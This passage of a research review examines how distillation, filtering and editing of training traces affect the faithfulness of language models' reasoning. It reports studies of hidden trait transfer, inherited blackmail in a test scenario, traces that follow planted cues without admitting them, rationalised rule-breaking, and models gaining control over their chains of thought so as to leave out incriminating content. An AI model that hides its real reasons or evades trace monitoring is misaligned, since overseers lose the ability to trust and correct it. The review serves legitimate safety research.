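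Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for this transfer. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity, on average, in one direction. That shift affects what the model writes about animals and, slightly, which numbers it writes. A student trained on the numbers can predict them better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of cats. When the researchers cancelled the direction inside the teacher but left the instruction in its prompt, the students acquired almost none of the trait. This explains why a search for offending content finds nothing, since the numbers contain nothing about cats. It also explains why transfer between different models is weak, since they represent the same idea by different directions.

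Later experiments suggest that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in starting parameters and in the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When they came from two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

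Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy training, in which the student samples the text and the teacher supplies the token probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Training on its own samples therefore doesn't prevent a student from acquiring another model's preferences when that model scores every token.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues observed transfer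 with all parameters trained, but in a model with only 160 million of them. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that the effect is real but easy to disrupt.

### Traits that survive filtering between models

Filtering also fails in more ordinary ways. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why in June 2026, because the contents of the fine-tuning data matter a great deal for Gemini models. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an earlier Google DeepMind post in the same series, reported that Gemini models that had only gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on safety tests.

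The team studied three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on various teachers' responses to them. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on responses from other companies' models. Distress depended much less on which model was the teacher.

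The team next looked for the responses responsible for the date confusion and the blackmail. For 734 prompts, a response mentioned a date, and for 540, a response involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's responses to the date prompts with those from Olmo's data removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the roleplay prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect.

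This result makes sense if the trait is not stored in particular examples. Deleting the roleplay prompts leaves the student without guidance on roleplay, so it generalizes from the teacher's remaining responses, while replacing the responses to those prompts gives it different behavior to copy.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the pattern with open-weight models. A Gemma model that blackmailed nearly every time in the test scenario wrote traces and answers for 20,000 ordinary prompts. A Nemotron student trained on them blackmailed in 25.8% of runs, up from 4.7%. The rate was 26.2% after Conmy deleted the 844 roleplay prompts, and 8.7% after another model rewrote the responses to those prompts. A different student picked up almost no blackmail from the same teacher.

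In another of Conmy's experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about Chinese politics. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as touching on such topics. A Llama student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 honestly answered questions on the subject lowered the rate to near 5%.

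Google DeepMind's team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student began from different parameters. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between different models, which weakens that argument, though the effect was usually small. Generalisation from milder versions of a trait, which a classifier misses, is at least as plausible an explanation as subliminal learning.

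All of these studies measured preferences and behaviour, not faithfulness. But an inherited trait poses a problem for faithfulness, because it can influence the student's answers even though, after careful filtering, no training trace mentions it. A direct test would train one student on filtered mathematics traces from a teacher that prefers owls and another on traces from a neutral teacher, then ask both to choose an animal for a logo and explain the choice. If the first student chose owls more often but mentioned only their shape and colour in its traces, it would have failed a cue test in which the cue was part of its own parameters.

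### Compressed traces

Editing, unlike filtering, changes the words of a trace. The aim is often to save money, since long traces are expensive to train on and teach the student to write at length. After filtering, Griot and colleagues had two other models shorten each trace while preserving its essential steps. Llama-3.3-70B cut the Qwen teacher's traces to 14.2% of their length on average, and Ministral-14B cut them to 8.6%. Both models received the final answer along with the trace, so the compressed text is answer-conditioned too.

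The table shows the accuracy of three students trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's traces, averaged over all the test questions.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Full traces gave the best overall accuracy in every comparison, including those with a second teacher and those that trained all the parameters. Compression lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 8.5 percentage points, but the students' traces were 3 to 19 times shorter.

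For the larger students, the loss was greatest on medical questions and smallest on science. Griot and colleagues think that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and dosages, so there is less to cut. Compression helped in one mathematics case. When the researchers trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters, it scored 67.1% on mathematics after learning from full traces and 70.2% after learning from Llama-compressed ones. The student trained on full traces often reached the 8,192-token limit before answering, so the gain came from finishing within the limit.

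A shorter training text could lower accuracy by giving the student less to learn from. To check, the researchers cut each full trace off at the length of its Ministral version and kept the final answer. Students with 0.8 and 8 billion parameters usually did worse when trained on these truncated traces than on compressed ones. The larger students did about equally well with both, but wrote more after training on truncated traces. Qwen3.5-9B with all parameters trained wrote a median of 316 tokens after training on truncated traces and 148 after training on compressed ones.

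A truncated trace stops partway through the work and then gives the right answer. A student model that learns from it has to do the missing steps within its layers or guess, and either way its own trace will leave out how it reached the answer. Compression can have the same effect on a smaller scale when it merges several steps into one. The study measured only accuracy and length, so it does not show how often this happens.

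### Edits to wording and format

Other edits change a trace's style but not its length. They could teach a student model that its trace should follow an external specification, regardless of the model's underlying computation. An April 2026 METR research note by Nishimura-Gasparian tested something close to this by training models to follow instructions about their traces, such as reasoning in capital letters.

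The training traces were composite. Each of four open-weight models first answered a prompt that contained no such instruction. The researcher then edited the trace to comply with one and added the instruction to the prompt, so the model had never actually followed it. There were six kinds of edit:

- putting all the letters in capitals
- deleting every comma
- adding a disclaimer at the end
- wrapping the text in JSON, a data format
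- having GPT-4.1 translate it
- having GPT-4.1 shorten it to fit a word limit, and cutting it off if it was still too long

After fine-tuning on 240 such examples, the models followed instructions about their traces 8.8% of the time on a separate test, up from 2.9%. Leaving out the one instruction that closely resembled a training instruction reduced the gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0. The models also got better at avoiding particular words, which none of the edits had taught. After training, one model began and ended its reasoning on a genomics problem with a sentence saying that the reasoning was not suspicious.

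The test came from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published a month earlier. OpenAI had run it on 13 reasoning models. The most advanced ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. OpenAI considers this reassuring, because a model that can't leave out a word on request may also be unable to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered one model's score more than tenfold, whereas fine-tuning on edited traces raised scores.

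An increase to 8.8% is small in absolute terms. Nishimura-Gasparian takes the speed of the change as a sign that the models already had the ability, and has not shown that the change made them harder to monitor. The study also did not measure faithfulness, and a trace in capital letters can be as faithful as any other. However, after training on edited traces that never discussed the added instruction, the models generally discussed such instructions less. This is relevant to faithfulness because the models had learned to let an instruction shape the text without mentioning it.

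The baseline has also risen since March. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model controls its traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. The news site Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence does not link the rise to edited training traces. METR's experiment shows only that training on such traces can also increase a model's control.

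### Which edits remove steps

An edit that looks cosmetic can remove something the answer needed. Capital letters turn the variables x and X into one. Deleting commas turns the point (1, 3) into (1 3). Deleting "wait" may take away the recalculation that would have followed it. Conversely, cutting a whole line can be harmless. Consider this trace:

> Okay, 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

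An editor could shorten a trace for 17 × 24 to "340 + 68 = 408". A student model that can multiply 17 by 4 in one pass loses only a line of text, but one that can't will have to guess the 68. Whether the edit removed only words or a necessary step therefore depends on the student as well as the text.

A developer could measure this before any training. For each result r that survives the edit, let the untrained student read the text before it in both versions, and compute

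g = log₂ p(r | Q, original text before r) − log₂ p(r | Q, edited text before r).

If the student gives 68 a probability of 0.99 with the deleted line and 0.95 without it, g is about 0.06 bits, and the edit removed only words. If the probability without the line is 0.05, g is about 4.3 bits, and the edit removed a step that this student needs. Deleting an equal amount of text at random would provide a comparison. The measurement has to focus on the results, because an average over all tokens can mislead. In Griot and colleagues' experiment, truncated traces were easier to predict overall than compressed ones, but students usually learned less from the truncated ones.

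A large g indicates a risk that the student will learn to do the missing step internally, but it doesn't show whether this happens. To find out, the developer could train one student on the original traces and another on the edited ones, then test both on new problems that require the step. If the second student does as well without writing the step, it probably computes the step internally. If it does worse, it is probably guessing.

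This procedure would still miss one kind of damage. For example, a teacher's trace might include the remark "the professor in the question favours B, so I'll lean that way", followed by a calculation that supports B. An editor told to keep the essential logical steps might well delete the remark. The remaining results would be as predictable as before, and the student's accuracy might not change, but the trace would have lost its only mention of what decided the answer. A developer can check for this by planting cues in some of the teacher's prompts and counting how many traces mention them before and after editing. If the count falls, the edit is removing reasons. Running the same test on the two students would show whether the second has learned to leave them out.

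## Traces written by another model

Distillation trains a student model on text from a different, usually stronger, teacher model. If the teacher writes each trace in one run, under the prompt that the student will see, with no answer key and no later editing, the trace could accurately describe how the teacher reached its answer. But the student has different knowledge and can compute less in a single pass through its layers, so the same trace may not accurately describe how the student reached its own answer.

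### Facts the student has to guess

A stronger teacher writes traces using knowledge in its parameters that the student lacks. The student has to guess at that knowledge, much as it has to guess at what was in the prompt of a writer who had seen the answer. If a teacher explains a diagnosis by naming the hormone involved, a student that doesn't know the hormone learns to name a plausible one with the same confidence.

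Training on another model's traces could make a student's own traces less accurate. In an invented example, explaining a set of cases takes 100 facts, of which the student has learned 70. Before training on the teacher's traces, it states those 70 and guesses at 15 of the others. If one guess in three is right, 10 of its 85 claims are false, or about 12%. The training then leads it to state a fact wherever the teacher would. Unless it also learns the missing facts, it now guesses at all 30 and gets 20 wrong, so 20% of its claims are false.

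Such a trace can still be faithful if the student really uses the wrong hormone to choose between the options, but it presents a guess as knowledge.

A trace may also leave out much of what the teacher computed. An experiment with web tasks suggests that this can harm a student.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter student trained on traces from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in a benchmark when the teacher had a reduced thinking budget, and 24.4% when it had a high one. The high budget did not make the visible traces longer. The researchers suspect that more of the teacher's thinking was hidden and that the visible traces were closer to summaries. But a student trained with the traces removed completed 33.6% of the tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation unless a partial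 trace is worse than none. The experiment did not measure faithfulness.

According to the LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, Qwen models became less capable after training on outputs from a stronger teacher model, either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A line fitted to the results predicted substantial losses even when teacher and student performed equally well. The losses were only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's text was under the student model, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

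Some developers hide their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders may train on approximate reconstructions of it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) discusses this practice. The reconstructions are answer-conditioned, meaning that the model writing them is given the answer. Their wording strongly affects the accuracy of students trained on them. Wang trained two students on the same answers from GPT-6.1 Sol but with different reconstructed traces. One student solved 59.2% of the problems in a coding benchmark, and the other solved 3.7%.

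### A medical audit

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked what happens to the individual steps when a student learns from a stronger model. They worked with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where a trace makes many claims that the final choice of option does not test. The procedure had five stages:

1. A DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher answered 10,178 training questions without seeing the answer key. The researchers kept traces that reached the right option, up to two per question.
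2. If the teacher gave five wrong answers in a row, the researchers showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that. These answer-hinted traces made up 870 of the final 20,356, or 4.3%.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on all the traces.
4. The original and distilled models each answered 1,273 test questions, and a script split one trace per question into steps.
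5. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain.

The judge's input was the question, the correct answer and a single step, so a persuasive argument elsewhere in the trace could not affect its judgment. Its "style-blind" prompt instructed it to consider only the facts and ignore tone, fluency and expressions of certainty. The error rates below exclude the uncertain steps.

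| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Correct answers, majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps flagged as wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps flagged as wrong where both models chose the right option | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The student improved on every usual measure, but the judge flagged half of its steps as errors, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. After distillation, the student wrote fewer steps than before but made about a third more errors. Flagged steps rose from 3,117 to 4,113, while correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058.

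In one example, the original and distilled versions of the student both chose the right option and also discussed a wrong one. The original discussed it correctly, but the distilled version equated impaired diluting ability with impaired concentrating ability, which are different kidney problems. The mistake doesn't show in the final answer, so a filter that keeps traces with correct answers would have kept this one.

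The answers could improve without better steps because most of the gain came from questions that the student could already get right some of the time. On 196 questions, the right option was the second most common answer in the original model's 64 attempts, and distillation made it the most common on 123 of them. The share of attempts that chose the right option rose by only 4.7 percentage points across the whole test, but a small shift can change which answer is most common when the top two are close.

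A reader would not notice the change from the tone either, because the amount of cautious wording stayed almost the same. In both versions, steps with words such as "may" or "likely" were about 24 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, but the claims the student made without caution had also become less reliable.

### Was the judge right?

A judge model can make medical mistakes, and it may be biased against one writing style. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked two clinical experts to label 450 steps without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had assessed them.

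| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Second expert | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

Both experts found a rise of about 13 points, compared with the judge's 20. The judge's figure may therefore be too high, but the rise itself seems real. The experts agreed with each other on 81.6% of steps.

The error rate also rose in other checks. It went from 28.8% to 46.2% when the judge couldn't see the right answer, and it still rose when the researchers had the original's steps rewritten as smooth prose and the distilled model's as numbered outlines. With two smaller judge models, the increases were about 8 points, though these models left more than half of the steps unlabeled.

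The rise in flagged diagnostic steps is less certain. Given the answer key, the judge flagged 61.8% of the distilled model's steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, double the original rate. Without the key, it flagged 43.3%, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. The judge may have been marking down reasonable hypotheses because they pointed to an option other than the one in the key.

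### The effect of the hinted traces

To see how much the answer-hinted traces contributed, Jiang and colleagues trained another student without them. On the first 500 test questions, the average rise in errors per question fell from 16.0 points to 11.8. The answer-hinted traces, about 4% of the training data, accounted for about a quarter of the rise.

That large share fits the evidence that reasoning towards a known answer makes poor training material, but the hints may not be the only cause. The teacher received hints only on questions it kept getting wrong, so removing the hinted traces also removed much of the material the teacher knew least about. Each student was also trained only once, so a second run might give a somewhat different figure.

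Most of the effect remained without any hints. The share of hinted traces also does not explain the results with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. Its data contained more hinted traces (11.0%), yet its student's error rate rose only to 41.1%. A smaller knowledge gap between teacher and student would explain this better, though the two also belong to the same model family and may write more alike.

### Where the pattern stops

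Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and subjects. The first five rows of the table use samples of 500 medical questions. The last two rows cover separate students trained on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and school science (ARC-Challenge).

| Student and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Steps flagged before | Steps flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
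| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The effect was smaller in the larger Qwen models, as one would expect if they had to guess fewer facts. There was no clear change in science, where the students' explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. In mathematics the error rate rose, but the teacher's steps were worse than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%), so the student may just have imitated the teacher's less accurate steps.

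Mistral-7B, the weakest model at the start, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the traces taught it medical competence it had lacked, whereas the stronger students mainly learned to sound like experts. However, the improvement in Mistral's steps depends on how uncertain cases are counted. The judge was uncertain about 14.9% of the distilled model's steps and almost none of the original's. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation.

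The researchers conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert but lacks the expert's knowledge. Two further medical tests support this. On one, the distilled Qwen3-8B was no more accurate than the original, but its error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

All of these figures measure trace validity, specifically whether the stated facts are correct. Jiang and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

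### When the answer becomes fixed

One part of the audit comes closer to measuring faithfulness. To check for post-hoc rationalisation, the researchers ran an early answering test on both models. After each reasoning step, they recorded the probability the model gave to the option it eventually chose.

Before any reasoning, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The answer became stable after an average of 1.35 steps in the original and 1.69 in the distilled model. The lowest probability during the reasoning also fell, from 0.69 to 0.49. Distillation had made the answer depend somewhat more on the trace, so the extra errors were not a sign that the trace had stopped affecting the answer.

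These results rule out that the model settles on its answer before it writes anything, but it could still be guessing in its first sentence. The distilled traces had about seven steps, so an answer that is stable after 1.69 steps is still fixed early.

### Distilled models that need their traces

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that answers depended much more on the trace in three models that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1 than in three ordinary instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions in common sense, law-school reasoning, science and other subjects, once without a trace and once after writing one.

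The distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Many of the distilled models' changes corrected a wrong answer, so their traces were clearly useful.

The 65% needs careful interpretation because the distilled models were often close to chance without a trace. On five-option common-sense questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 20% without a trace and 71% with one. A random first pick among five options would differ from the final answer 80% of the time. In such cases, the model had hardly any initial judgement for the trace to overturn.

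Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, scored 74% on those questions with or without a trace, so the base model probably had the knowledge needed to answer immediately. A student that has only seen answers after long traces may have lost the ability to answer immediately, or may never have learned it. Its dependence on the trace would then come from the format of its training, not the difficulty of the questions. The pattern was also not uniform, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86% on reading-comprehension questions with or without a trace.

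Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer at each step of the trace. In the distilled models it rose during the trace, often sharply near the end. They take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary, but the rise could also occur because the last step often states the conclusion, which the model then only has to repeat.

### Traces that steer without admitting why

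Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a cue test, in which the cue was either a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. A trace passed only if it gave the cue as the reason for the answer.

They expected that a model which followed a cue without mentioning it would favour the suggested option from the start, so the trace would have no effect on its answer. The reasoning models behaved that way. In the two smaller distilled models, however, the probability of the suggested option often rose over the course of the trace, even though the cue was never mentioned there.

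One of the professor prompts shows how this could happen. It asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and says that a professor favours "train station" over options such as "bookstore". A model influenced by the professor might write about station kiosks and travellers who want something to read. Each sentence would make the answer "train station" more likely, even though the professor's opinion had determined what the model wrote.

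Conversely, QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged the cue when its confidence in the suggested option had been high from the start. In these cases, the trace correctly reported the cue's influence but had little effect on the answer. Tests of causal dependence would wrongly mark the kiosk trace as faithful and these traces as unfaithful.

The admission rates allow a rough comparison between distilled models and related models trained in other ways. The rates are percentages of cue-driven changes, corrected for changes that could be due to chance.

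| Model | Common sense, metadata | Common sense, professor | Science, metadata | Science, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 | 34 | 0 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41 | 33 | 17 | 43 |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 72 | 42 | 33 | 41 |

On this test, the distilled models were more faithful than their instruction-tuned counterparts, which is evidence against the idea that training on another model's traces always makes a student less faithful. The comparison is confounded, though, because the instruction-tuned models were trained differently and longer traces offer more chances to mention a cue.

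The distilled Llama's scores also suggest that it did not learn to report influences in general. When it followed a cue on science questions, it reported the professor's influence half of the time and never reported the metadata's. It may instead have learned to comment on what a user says, since R1's traces probably contain many such remarks. The professor's opinion came with the question "What do you think?", which invites a comment.

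### Does the student read a trace as the teacher does?

Another way to compare the two models is to see which parts of a trace they use. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces from a seven-billion-parameter distilled model. Both models then processed 128 of the teacher's traces, and the study measured how much each sentence received of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. After training, the student's attention more closely matched the teacher's in which sentences were important.

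This suggests that a student can learn some of the teacher's way of processing a trace as well as its wording. The researchers reasonably call it a first sanity check. Attention shows where a model takes information from but not how it uses that information, and both models were reading the teacher's text. The student could attend to the right sentences in that text and still misreport in its own traces how it reached an answer.

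### An early before-and-after study

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning. They adapted the tests of Lanham and colleagues, so they use "faithfulness" to mean causal dependence.

The Llama model's dependence on its trace generally fell after fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions, while the two GPT models' dependence changed little. The study provides little evidence about distillation, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that fine-tuning harms faithfulness. Except in mathematics, the training data had questions and answers with no reasoning steps, and a model trained to answer directly can be expected to depend less on a trace.

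Some traces had also broken down into repetition. When asked about a man with a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama model repeated in step after step that this was "a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately". Removing such sentences could hardly change the answer. The mathematics data did include written solutions, and Lobo and colleagues report that the Llama model trained on it depended on its traces more than the Llama models trained on the medical and common-sense data.

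None of these studies measured whether one student's traces became more or less faithful after it learned from another model's traces. Lobo and colleagues compared the same models but didn't train them on a teacher's reasoning, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models with different histories. An experimenter could use the medical students to test this, giving the original and distilled Qwen3-8B the same planted cues and counting how often each admitted following them. Training another copy of the original on its own correct traces for the same questions would show how much of any change came from the teacher and how much from fine-tuning itself.

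### When the teacher rationalises

The teachers discussed so far were better informed than the student but not biased. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher with a known bias, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes. When a rule required the guaranteed option, this teacher sometimes argued its way around the rule. This is motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner starts with a preference and then finds arguments for it.

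Koghuashvili fine-tuned six copies of the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B. Three learned from the biased teacher's traces and answers, and three from the unmodified model's. Within each group, the students trained on different material:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Student models trained on the biased teacher's responses also learned to rationalise breaking the rule. The same happened when Koghuashvili used a Gemma model and R1-Distill-Llama-8B as students, so the effect doesn't require teacher and student to share a base model.

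Rationalising could appear even after training on dilemmas where no choice broke a rule. A filter for rule-breaking would have removed nothing from that data. The student may have separately learned both a preference for gambles and a habit of arguing for them. When it was later given a rule that forbade the gamble, it could combine the two into an excuse that never appeared in its teacher's training text.

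Such an excuse is unfaithful if the student's preference decided its choice but the reason given in the trace is that the rule doesn't apply. Swapping which option the rule forbids would help test this. If the student reads the rule loosely whenever that permits a gamble, and strictly whenever the rule forbids the safe option, its interpretation of the rule is not guiding its choice.

The result matters for developers who use reinforcement learning on one model and then distil it into others, because the later models can acquire the fault without ever receiving the reward that produced it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's filtering experiments, notes that such transfer can also be useful, since a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once one teacher has it.

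A teacher model trained to report what influenced its answers might pass that behavior on to the student. The student could then learn to write that a cue, such as a professor's opinion, had changed its answer, whether or not this was true. Testing for this requires cases where the cue was present but did not change the answer. If the student has learned to report its actual influences, it should credit the cue much less often in those cases than in cases where the cue did change the answer.

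## Grading the steps instead of the answer

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a trace, so it could catch mistakes that an answer check misses, such as the distilled medical model's confusion of two kidney problems. It is meant to make the steps valid. Whether it also makes traces more faithful depends on whether the model uses those steps to reach its answer.

### How a model learns to grade steps

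*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of grader. An outcome grader takes a question q and a complete response and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A step grader, or process reward model, estimates

pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ),

the probability that step xₜ is correct, given the question and the earlier steps.

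To train a step grader, developers need a label for each step. They have several ways of getting one:

- People read the trace and mark the errors. This is slow and expensive.
- A model continues the trace many times from the step in question. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how earlier methods use the share of continuations that reach the right answer to label the step.
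- Another language model judges each step.
- A proof checker tests a formal version of each step.

Continuations measure how often the model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is valid. If a trace contains "17 × 4 = 58" and the model corrects the error in six of eight continuations, the wrong step still scores 0.75. Von Recum and colleagues found that current reasoning models recover from most inserted errors, so this method may overrate many wrong steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared graders trained on three sources of labels using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Human labels produced the best grader with the least data, followed by labels from a model judge and then continuations.

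The grader is usually a language model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to label each step positive, negative or neutral by predicting a single token after it. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Three steps at 0.97 give a score of 0.91, but a solution with one step at 0.03 scores at most 0.03. A developer can use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of many sampled traces for a user or a training set.

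### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of grading steps with grading answers. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

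The study measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 correct answers per model. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a majority vote or a grader selected one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
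|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers, as in STaR | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions that an outcome grader ranked highest | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
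| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers about equally often, but when they answered correctly, the first model's traces contained errors far more often. The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, because the 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both annotators had to agree on an error and 7.1% if one were enough.

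Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome grader did almost as well as the step grader. It had trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar idea by rewarding a grader only for judging the outcome correctly, and reports that the grader also gets better at judging individual steps.

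A trace can contain an error and still be faithful. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The sentence is wrong, but the model may well have used the 6 to get 12. Uesato and colleagues caution that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning.

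Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked with harder competition problems and far more labels. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as the PRM800K dataset. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current grader had scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because those revealed the grader's mistakes. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

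The step grader selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it selected a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the large step and outcome graders had trained on different data, the researchers also trained small graders on identical solutions, and those trained with step labels again did better.

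These percentages measure how often the final answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues did not report how many of the selected solutions contained a wrong step, so their results include no equivalent of Uesato and colleagues' trace error. They also did not use the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They argue that process supervision is likely to produce more interpretable reasoning because it rewards a process that people endorse, but their experiment tested only how well a grader selects among finished solutions.

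### Step grading in 2025 and 2026

Graders that do well on short solutions can fail on long proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators spent more than 500 hours checking the steps of advanced models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. One leading step grader scored 78.3 at finding errors on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

Proofs have no final answer to check, and few people can label their steps. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Claude model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's language. Lean tested the formal steps in order, and a second model decided whether the first failure was a mathematical error or only a fault in the formal code. The prose steps before the first mathematical error got the label "correct" and the rest "incorrect". This produced 152,005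 labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

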